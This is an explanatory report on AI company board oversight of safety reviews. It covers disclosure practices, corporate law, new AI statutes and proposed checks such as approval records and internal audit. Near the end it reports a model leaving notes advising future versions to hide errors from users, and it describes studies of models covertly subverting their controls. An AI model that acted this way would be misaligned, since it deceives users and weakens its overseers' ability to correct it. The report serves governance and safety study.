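Google's parent company, Alphabet, has ten directors, seven of them independent. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that the whole board oversees AI and that its meetings "regularly and extensively" cover AI strategy. Since October 2025, a Risk and Compliance Committee of independent directors has also overseen legal, operational and reputational risks, including AI risks "as needed". In describing this oversight, Alphabet doesn't mention the Launch Review forum or promise to notify the directors of a release.

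A Canadian shareholder group, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), wanted Alphabet to give its audit committee a formal duty to oversee AI. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) argued that splitting the work between the full board and three committees "diffuses accountability". SHARE's main concern was human rights. It noted that in 2025 Google had dropped a promise not to develop AI for certain weapons and surveillance, and that shareholders couldn't tell whether the board had known. SHARE also traced the new risk committee to the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit about competition law, in which Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years, so the committee wasn't created mainly to deal with AI.

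Alphabet answered that broad committee charters let directors be "nimble and flexible", and that oversight by the full board was clearer than leaving AI to one committee. This has some merit, because AI now affects almost everything Google does. But directors can discuss AI strategy at every meeting without learning whether a panel approved a particular feature. Under SHARE's proposal, the committee would have taken "significant" AI matters to the full board, but someone would still have had to tell the committee about a disputed release.

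Some Alphabet directors have another source of information, Google's AGI Futures Council, which brings board members together with senior managers and makes recommendations to the board and management. Its subjects include technical safety, so a director on the council may learn a lot about how Google thinks about risk. But the council deals with long-term questions, and Google describes it as a complement to the launch reviews, not part of them.

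### Meta's senior decision-makers

In April 2026 Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". Under the new framework, staff anticipate a model's risks, evaluate and reduce them, and then reach a decision. A finding at any stage can go to a centralised review that includes senior decision-makers.

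Involving senior people early is a good idea because they can still change the plan before customers expect a launch. OpenAI's staff did not have that chance with GPT-4o. But "senior decision-makers" could mean Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, the head of the company's AI lab or a committee of executives. A board director would need a more exact answer to know who was responsible.

Meta announced the framework on the day it launched a new model, Muse Spark. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively under the framework. Because the two came out together, outsiders couldn't check the review against commitments Meta had made beforehand.

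Meta treats some additions to a model as separate decisions. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the evidence and process behind the original model's launch. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers an added mode in which several AI agents work together and reason for longer. Staff ran the tests most relevant to that mode, and Meta made a separate decision to release it. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a later version that outside developers could build into their own agents, and Meta accounted for that freedom in its tests. If OpenAI had written a similar report for each of the disputed GPT-4 features, it would be much easier to tell which ones the panel had approved.

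Zuckerberg has also said that Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. He was implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so the delay supported his argument that companies can restrain themselves. The claim may well be true, but it comes from Meta's own chief executive, and nothing in it shows whether safety staff asked for the delay, whether anyone objected, or when the directors learned of it.

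Meta has also delayed releases for reasons other than safety. It repeatedly postponed developers' access to Muse Spark because of testing bugs and infrastructure needs, according to reports cited by Open Source For You. A late release alone is therefore poor evidence that a safety panel held it back.

Zuckerberg also said in an interview that it is "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models and not release them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). He believes safety comes from checks and balances and wide access. That view is compatible with a short delay to fix a fault. But a Meta reviewer who thought a model should never be released would have to persuade a chief executive who thinks withholding models is itself dangerous.

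SHARE credits Meta with giving a standing board committee formal oversight of generative AI, and cites the charter of its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee. That is clearer than Alphabet's "as needed", but it is not a promise that the committee will see the results for Muse Spark before a launch.

### Microsoft's own review

Microsoft reviews both the models it develops and products that use OpenAI's models. In 2022 and 2023, it also shared the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI for OpenAI's most capable models.

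Microsoft published its Frontier Governance Framework in 2025. OpenAI later gave a different document the same name. As METR explains, Microsoft rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking and advanced autonomy. A model is rated medium if it gives some help to an expert working on a known chemical or biological threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to somebody with only a general science education. Microsoft defines these levels with descriptions instead of test scores because the science is still developing, so the ratings depend a lot on who judges what counts as "meaningful".

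Under Microsoft's framework, staff send their assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Microsoft has also set conditions under which it would stop developing a model, not only hold back its release.

According to SHARE, Microsoft has given a board committee formal oversight of responsible AI. SHARE cites the charter of the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, whose directors must divide their attention between AI and several other large subjects. The information the committee receives about individual releases isn't public.

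The best-documented questionable release at Microsoft is still the GPT-4 test in India, which reportedly went ahead without the joint panel's approval. Nobody has explained whether Microsoft's own executives approved it. If they did, they may have thought their approval was enough. This is a risk whenever a company needs approval from both its own reviewers and a shared panel.

### xAI's risk owners

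xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Its Risk Management Framework covers malicious use and loss of control over AI systems. METR notes that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most developers. Scores are easier for directors to check, but xAI describes its thresholds and procedures as ones that it "may utilize", which is hardly a commitment.

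According to METR's December 2025 comparison, xAI had conditions for stopping a release but not for stopping development. It also had no schedule for its tests. It had not committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities during them, and a low score is less reassuring if testers don't try hard to do that.

xAI's framework provides for risk owners, people responsible for reducing a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. This should make it easy for a director to know whom to ask. But being responsible for a risk isn't the same as having the authority to hold up a release, and it is unclear who decides if a risk owner objects and Musk wants to launch. Nobody appears to have published a detailed account of how xAI decided on any particular release. Outsiders know much more about OpenAI's reviews, largely because Musk took OpenAI to court.

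### Large companies and controlling founders

If the Launch Review forum refused to approve a Gemini feature and Google's managers released it anyway, the news would have to pass from Google DeepMind to Google's management and then to Alphabet's before it reached an Alphabet director. At each step, someone could decide that one feature was too small a matter for a board that also oversees search, advertising, cloud computing and self-driving cars. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet and sits on Alphabet's board, so the route may be short in practice. The directors would then depend heavily on him for this information, as OpenAI's independent directors depended on Altman.

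Audit and risk committees also usually look for threats to the company, such as fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. They could therefore treat a release that is legal and profitable but dangerous to the public as a minor concern. But the board of a large listed company has some strengths that OpenAI's board lacked in 2022. Alphabet's independent directors meet without managers at every regular board meeting, and the board can hire outside advisers without management's consent.

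Founders who control the votes limit what directors can do with the information they get. Zuckerberg owns a minority of Meta's shares but controls a majority of the votes. Meta's directors could refuse to support a release or dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them, so realistically they can stop him only by persuading him.

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, which together make a majority. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1%. If the directors lost confidence in what Pichai told them about a safety review, they could dismiss him with the founders' support. The directors would be in a much weaker position if the founders wanted the release.

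Founder control doesn't fully explain why SHARE's proposal got less than 4% of the vote in June 2026. Even if Page and Brin cast all their votes against it, only about a tenth of the remaining votes were in favour. Most other investors apparently didn't think Alphabet's board needed a formal duty to oversee AI, or didn't like SHARE's version of one.

### The six companies compared

Any board of directors has general authority over its managers, so the table's fourth column lists a more specific board power where a company has published one. The OpenAI row combines the company's framework with promises it made in 2024 and 2025.

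| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the board receives about a release | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone he designates | The board. The Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release | A briefing on safety evaluations for "major" releases | Presumably before |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under its general authority | The Risk Report, the decision and staff feedback. Nothing promised for releases between reports | After managers approve the report, except when the board must approve it too |
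| Google DeepMind | Two councils advise on safety. Their role in a particular release is not disclosed | Launch Review forum | Alphabet's board, under its general authority | Regular discussion of AI strategy. Findings on individual releases: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Staff, through a centralised review | "Senior decision-makers" | The board, under its general authority, though Zuckerberg can replace the directors | A committee oversees generative AI. Findings on individual releases: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
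| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board, under its general authority | A committee oversees responsible AI. Findings on individual releases: not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Not disclosed. Risk owners are responsible for particular risks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

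## What does the law require a board to be told?

Most of these companies haven't promised to show their directors a safety panel's findings, and the law rarely requires them to. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, courts expect directors to set up a way to hear about serious risks and officers to pass on what they know. The new AI laws mostly govern what a company tells the public and regulators. California's law is a partial exception because it requires companies to share some staff complaints with directors.

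### Ice cream, aeroplanes and the duty of oversight

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware decision, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million over claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. The judge, William Allen, thought the stockholders would probably have lost, and approved a modest settlement. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings them the information they need. A director breaches this duty by making no effort to set one up, or by deliberately ignoring the warnings it produces.

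The Delaware Supreme Court gave the duty more force in 2019, in a case involving the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Listeria in Blue Bell's products had killed three people, and the company had recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A lower court had dismissed a stockholder's lawsuit because the directors had received reports from managers and outsiders about the company's operations, according to JD Supra.

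Chief Justice Strine reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no requirement that managers report bad results to the directors. Managers had allegedly received several warnings while giving the directors mostly good news. Blue Bell replied that government inspectors already visited its factories. The court wrote that complying with regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety" (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

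Blue Bell's managers chose when to report to the board and what to include. When nobody mentioned listeria at a meeting, the directors couldn't tell whether the factories were clean or the managers had kept quiet. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty with Microsoft's test in India, which they discovered only because an employee spoke up.

Boeing's directors faced a similar lawsuit after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors heard about safety mainly when managers chose to raise it. After the first crash, they allegedly accepted the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe.

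After this decision, the law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised directors to document their safety oversight in a form that the company could give to stockholders. Delaware lets stockholders demand some of a company's books and records before they sue, and if the minutes never mention safety, a court may infer that the directors never discussed it. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right, mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so a stockholder may find no record of a chief executive's spoken assurance.

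### Boeing's second case

Under the settlement of the first lawsuit, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to require managers to report to the board on safety.

In January 2024 a panel blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet because workers had not replaced four bolts. Stockholders sued again, but Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed their claims on 13 August. By then the directors were discussing safety at every board meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

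The stockholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with reports that the board had received, and argued that nearly all of them were red flags. Zurn thought they were yellow flags at most. One report covered employees who wrongly certified that they had completed a manufacturing step. In 2023 managers told the directors that their efforts to stop this had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But the managers were still working on it, so Zurn found no sign that the directors had ignored their duty in bad faith.

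An AI company's directors could probably protect themselves in the same way. If they hear at every meeting that the safety panel has concerns and that managers are addressing them, a court is unlikely to hold the directors liable when one of those concerns leads to a disaster. The law gives directors a strong reason to put safety on the agenda, but a much weaker reason to check whether the reports they get are too reassuring.

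Zurn also relied on a distinction between breaking the law and taking a business risk. She quoted an earlier decision: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." Directors have wide freedom to decide how much business risk to accept, but they may not let the company knowingly break the law. She also cited a 2022 decision in which the court noted that no Delaware court had yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

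Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulations. But in 2022, when OpenAI's directors allegedly heard that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three GPT-4 features, no AI law required that approval. A court could well have treated an early launch as a business risk, though California has since made that harder to argue.

### What officers owe the board

In January 2023, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight. Delaware's courts had until then expressly recognised that duty only for directors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers*. Laster refused to dismiss a claim against McDonald's former head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored evidence of sexual harassment and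 harassed employees himself.

Officers have to deal with warning signs in their own area or report them upward. If they get credible information that the company is breaking the law, they can't ignore it just because it concerns another department. They must also tell the board any facts they should realize could affect its decisions. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so it would be hard for them to argue that a missing safety approval was outside their area.

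Directors may generally trust what officers tell them unless they have grounds to suspect deception. This protects directors who believe a false assurance, at least until they learn it was false. Two journalistic accounts report that Helen Toner found in 2022 that the panel had not approved all the features. If so, OpenAI's directors had a reason to check the next assurance they received.

An officer is liable for poor oversight only if he acted in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring a red flag. An officer who misreads an email and tells the board that a panel approved three features has not acted in bad faith. He may have been careless, but in Delaware even gross negligence requires conduct that amounts to recklessness.

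The McDonald's lawsuit shows that plaintiffs can win a favourable ruling and still lose the case. On 1 March 2023, five weeks after recognising the new duty, the court dismissed the claims against both the former officers and the board, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

### Who can sue, and what public-benefit status adds

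Stockholders who sue over poor oversight do so on the company's behalf. They must normally ask the board to bring the claim first, unless they can show that too many directors couldn't consider the request impartially. The stockholders in the second Boeing case failed to show this. Showing it would be even harder if a chief executive had misled the board, because the directors he misled would have little to fear from a lawsuit against him. The court would probably let them decide whether to sue, even if they preferred to keep him in the job.

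Stockholders also have to connect the warnings to serious harm that followed. If managers launch two unapproved features and nothing goes wrong, the company may have no loss to recover.

In 2022, OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit, which has no stockholders, so a state attorney general would have been the outsider most likely to act.

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. A director can therefore vote to delay a profitable release on safety grounds without having to argue that the delay will increase profits later.

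Public-benefit status doesn't give directors a right to see any particular document. The law protects their decisions about how to balance shareholders' interests with the public benefit if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. The requirement to be informed gives them some reason to ask for a safety panel's findings, although a director who reads a summary and believes it may well meet that requirement.

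Members of the public can't sue if the directors get the balance wrong. In a private company, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can. At OpenAI, that stake would be worth billions of dollars. In a listed company such as Anthropic, shares worth $2 million are enough, so many more investors could bring a case.

### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

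These companies must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must explain, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and describe their "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". That wording doesn't mention the board, so a company could describe a safety panel and a responsible executive without mentioning its directors.

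The companies also have to follow the framework they publish. If a framework requires a panel to approve a release, going ahead without that approval now breaks the law as well as an internal rule. Directors who learn of this can no longer treat it as just a business risk. But the effect depends on how a company writes its framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, so a chief executive who rejects its advice hasn't necessarily broken the framework or the law.

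SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also bans some false statements. A developer may not make any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith" and was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake is not excused if the speaker should have checked.

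The first part of the ban is fairly narrow because of how the law defines catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the risk must be that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. A "somewhat controversial" feature of GPT-4 might have fallen well short of that definition. The second part could apply more easily, since a company can misreport whether it followed its own framework even when the feature turns out to be harmless.

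Lawmakers softened these rules before passing them. They added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. BillTrack50 lists the final maximum as $1 million, a small sum for a company with tens of billions in revenue. An official finding that the company had lied about safety could hurt it much more by damaging trust in it.

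The provision most useful to directors is in a chapter that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added to the state's Labor Code. The chapter protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

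Anthropic has promised its board quarterly updates, and SB 53 requires similar updates at all large developers, including OpenAI. Employees can also report concerns outside the company. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on these disclosures with names removed.

The channel has two weaknesses as a way to inform directors. A company can launch a model and withdraw it between quarterly updates. The law also covers only employees with safety duties, so it may not cover an engineer on a product team who notices that a launch has skipped its review.

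### New York, Illinois, Europe and the White House

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration begins in November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). These disclosures go to the public and the state, so directors would benefit mainly from reading what their own company published.

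Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers. An auditor who reads the panel's decisions could catch a missing approval that directors would never see. The audit would help a board only if it covered individual releases and the auditor reported to directors as well as managers.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives the board a more definite role. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks to the "management body in its supervisory function" or another suitable independent body. At an American company, the quoted phrase most naturally means the board of directors. A company can meet this commitment by making a board committee responsible for oversight and particular executives responsible for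 managing the risks.

The code also calls for someone to give the supervising body internal or, where appropriate, external assurance that the company's risk management works. This is better than relying on the chief executive's own account. But the assurance covers the process as a whole, and the code doesn't require anyone to send the directors a panel's decision on each feature. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

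On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it, NDTV Profit reported.

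Boeing also agreed to a board committee, but in a court-approved settlement. A company that neglects its promises under the accord risks only embarrassment. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board safety committees, so for them the promise of an outside auditor may be more useful.

### Three features, one approval

Suppose the chief executive of a large AI company, a Delaware corporation based in California, tells the directors today that the safety panel has approved three features, when it has approved only one. The company's published framework requires the panel to approve each feature, and all three could make a major cyberattack easier.

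| Rule | Does it cover what he told the directors? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | Yes, if he lied or deliberately concealed the missing approvals | The board. Stockholders, if the board can't judge the matter impartially |
| SB 53's ban on false statements | Unclear | California's attorney general |
| SB 53's staff channel | No, but a report about the missing approvals would reach the other directors | Employees with safety duties, then the directors |
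| RAISE Act | No. It isn't in force until January 2027 and concerns publication and reports to the state | New York's attorney general, from 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No, but an audit might find the missing approvals | An auditor who examined these features |
| EU Code of Practice | Not directly. It requires supervision of risk, and false information given to regulators is a separate matter | The European Commission |
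| White House accord | No enforceable rule | Nobody, in court |

The board has the simplest remedy, because it can correct the record, stop the launch or dismiss him without proving that he broke the law. Suing him would be harder. He breached his duty to the company if he knew that two approvals were missing, but probably not if a colleague had given him the wrong list. The directors who believed him would almost certainly not be liable, unless earlier false assurances had given them reason to doubt this one.

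It is unclear whether SB 53's ban on false statements covers a conversation in the boardroom. The ban isn't limited to public statements, and telling directors that all three features have the required approval is clearly a statement about complying with the framework. But the ban applies to statements made by the developer, and it is odd to say that a company has made a statement to itself when its chief executive misinforms the board. A court might take the wording literally, or might decide that lawmakers wanted to protect the public and regulators. California's attorney general would have a much clearer case if the company launched the two unapproved features, because it would have failed to follow its framework.

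The staff channel might not expose the false statement either. Members of the safety panel know that they approved only one feature, but they usually don't know what the chief executive told the board, and the directors haven't seen the panel's decision. A panel member would probably have nothing to report until the launch plans, or the launch itself, included all three features. Even if a member did report it, the law would allow the company up to three months to pass the report on.

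If the features belonged to OpenAI, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could also ask whether the company was complying with the safety oversight terms it agreed with them in 2025. But they would first need to hear about the statement, and none of these rules requires the directors to tell them.

Outsiders have more power once the company repeats the mistake to them. If it writes in its public report on the model that the panel approved every feature, SB 53's ban clearly covers that claim. The company may black out trade secrets and security details in the report, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), so investigators could ask for it long after the launch. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models,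 normally every three months, and the same ban would apply to a false claim there. The European Commission could fine the company under the AI Act if it gave false information in answer to a formal request.

Investors may also be able to sue a company over what it told them. Boeing's stockholders lost their second oversight case in Delaware, but a federal court let a separate lawsuit of this kind go ahead, and it was still pending in August 2026. If a listed company such as Anthropic wrote in a filing that a panel had approved three features when it had approved one, investors who lost money could make a similar claim. They would have to show that the error was important to them and that the company had made it knowingly or recklessly.

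## How could a board check what it is told?

The law gives directors reasons to ask about safety, but it rarely requires anyone to show them a safety panel's decision. A board that wants to check a chief executive's account has to arrange the check itself. Some arrangements would expose a mistake much sooner than others.

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, is due to launch on a Tuesday with three new features: reading a customer's files, browsing the web, and running code unsupervised. The company requires the panel to approve each feature. So far the panel has approved only file reading and is still testing the other two. On the Thursday before the launch, the chief executive tells the directors that the panel has approved all three. He may be lying or may have misread an email, but either way the directors need to learn before Tuesday that he is wrong.

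### An approval record from the panel

The simplest check is a one-page record for each feature, which the panel's chair signs. It would state the exact version of the feature, who may use it, the decision, any conditions and the date. The panel would send it to the directors and the managers at the same time, so no manager could edit it or hold it back.

By Thursday, a director would have one record marked "approved" and two marked "under review", so they could correct the chief executive during the meeting. If the panel sent only its approvals, the directors would have to guess whether the other two approvals were missing or just late.

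OpenAI once had something similar in its first Preparedness Framework, which called for the chair of the Safety Advisory Group to share the group's assessments with the board. The company dropped that rule in 2025.

The record takes little work, but it fails if people describe features loosely. If the panel approves "tool use" and managers take that to include running code, the record will appear to support the chief executive. Engineers may also change a feature after the chair has signed. And the panel can't send a record of a release it has never heard of, such as a repeat of Microsoft's test in India. The company could set up its release software so that engineers can't switch on a feature without a valid record. Someone will still be able to override the software, and the directors should hear about each override.

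Directors can also check what they are told about the panel's decisions by repeating it to the panel, as pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can catch a mishearing. After Thursday's meeting, the board's secretary could email the panel's chair the sentence "The panel has approved all three features" from the draft minutes and ask whether it is right. The panel could then correct a claim it might never have heard otherwise.

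### Private sessions with the panel

A one-page record is a poor way to convey that the panel had too little time or that experienced testers were uneasy, as some were about the 2025 OpenAI update that made its model flatter users. Directors are more likely to learn this by meeting panel members without managers present.

In many large clinical trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians examines the results while the trial is still running, and discusses them without the trial's organizers present. In 2002 one such committee recommended stopping a large American trial of hormone therapy, part of the Women's Health Initiative, because the harms outweighed the benefits, and the trial ended about three years early. But members of these committees don't usually work for the trial's sponsor, whereas an AI company's panel members are usually employees whose careers depend on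 its managers.

In the example, a session on Friday would expose the error if a director asked which features the panel had approved. A quarterly session would probably come too late. The sessions should be scheduled by default, because a director who has to request one signals distrust of the chief executive. The sessions also carry a risk for managers, because directors may start giving the panel instructions that the managers don't know about.

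### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff who do the risky work, which at an AI company means building and launching models. The second is the specialists who set rules for that work and challenge it, and it would normally include a safety panel. The third is internal audit, a team of employees who check whether everyone else is managing risk properly and report to the board.

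Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, applied this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, he argued that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and could be a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the audit function, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also calls for an audit function "isolated from peer pressure dynamics", along with board oversight and a named person responsible for each risk.

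Heron's auditors would probably arrive after the launch. They would sample recent releases, look for the panel's approval of each feature, and find that browsing and running code had launched without it. To discover that the chief executive had also misinformed the board, they would have to compare the board's minutes with the panel's decisions. Directors should ask for that comparison, because an employee may be reluctant to check the boss's statements without being asked.

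An audit is a weak way to stop an imminent launch. But auditors can find releases that never went to the panel, which the approval records would miss, and managers who expect an audit have a reason to be careful.

Boards in other industries have had mixed results in checking what they are told. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, found that managers had disguised billions of dollars of running costs as investments. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, but she took her findings to the chair of the board's audit committee. The company disclosed the false accounts the same month.

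Wells Fargo, an American bank, also had internal auditors who reported to its board while its staff were opening accounts that customers hadn't requested. The bank's independent directors investigated and found in 2017 that the auditors had generally judged the relevant controls effective. In 2015 a board committee had heard that the bank had dismissed 230 employees over the practice. Directors learned from the legal settlements of September 2016 that the total was about 5,300.

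A reporting line to the board isn't enough by itself, because Wells Fargo's directors had one and still got a badly wrong number. Cooper's case suggests that it also matters whether the chief auditor is willing to defy a senior manager, which is easier if only the board can hire or dismiss her. Two cases can't show how often a reporting line to the board works.

### Staff and advisers who work for the directors

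In 2022 Helen Toner reportedly discovered that GPT-4 approvals were missing by asking for the documentation herself. Before every launch, a few technical staff working for the board could request the panel's files, compare them with the managers' slides, and send the directors a page of differences. For Heron, this check might take ten minutes on Thursday afternoon.

A check would take much longer if directors had to ask managers for the files. The files might arrive too late, or include only what the managers considered relevant. Permanent access to the review panel's files is therefore probably more useful than an extra adviser. It also creates a security risk, because anyone who can read about a model's dangerous abilities is a target for spies.

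The board could instead hire outside specialists for a difficult case, such as a model that can evade monitoring, but they would know less about where the company keeps its records and whom to ask. Either way, directors who can't read the files themselves are trusting someone else's summary, though that person has no launch date to meet.

### A protected channel for employees

An engineer preparing Tuesday's launch may notice that nobody has approved the code feature. If she can report this directly to a director, the board could know by Friday. But California's law on staff reports allows a company to wait up to three months before sharing a report with its directors.

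Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots and air traffic controllers on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. People have filed well over a million reports, so they evidently trust the system.

An AI company would find it harder to protect the identity of an employee who reports a problem. Perhaps a dozen people know what the panel decided about Heron, and managers could guess which of them had spoken. Employees who saw OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026 may also be wary of reporting problems, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A director who receives no reports therefore can't tell whether there are no problems or employees are afraid to report them.

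### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe, and it doesn't normally record who approved the system. If the directors had Heron's safety case on Thursday, they would find a finished argument for file reading but not for browsing or running code. If the panel never approves a feature without a finished case, the directors could infer that two approvals were missing. Otherwise they would know only that nobody had yet shown those two features to be safe, which is arguably more important than whether the panel had approved them.

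A full case can take specialists weeks to write, and most directors couldn't evaluate it without help. Campos and colleagues describe a method that could give them something simpler. The company, or ideally a regulator, first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it will accept. One of their examples is at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Staff then work out how strong the protections must be at each level of capability to stay within that limit.

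To use invented numbers, the rule might require Heron's monitor to catch 99% of simulated attacks if Heron solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose the monitor catches 99.5% when Heron reads files but only 93% when Heron runs code. A director could see that the code feature isn't ready without understanding how the monitor works. Under this method, the company would have to pause development if it couldn't reach the required figure.

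The numbers in a safety case are its weak point, because staff choose the tasks and estimate how test scores translate into real attacks. A bad estimate can make a dangerous feature look acceptable. Managers also control when a draft goes to the board. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 don't make a safety case a condition of release, so its directors couldn't count on having one.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

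The embedded assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 come from the research groups Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme also supported its promises under the White House Accord.

The terms of the assessments differ widely. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is a reasonable worry, because OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment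 Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. The table also draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Two reports, subject to redaction |
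| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
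| Goodfire | Faults that researchers can find by examining a model's internals during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

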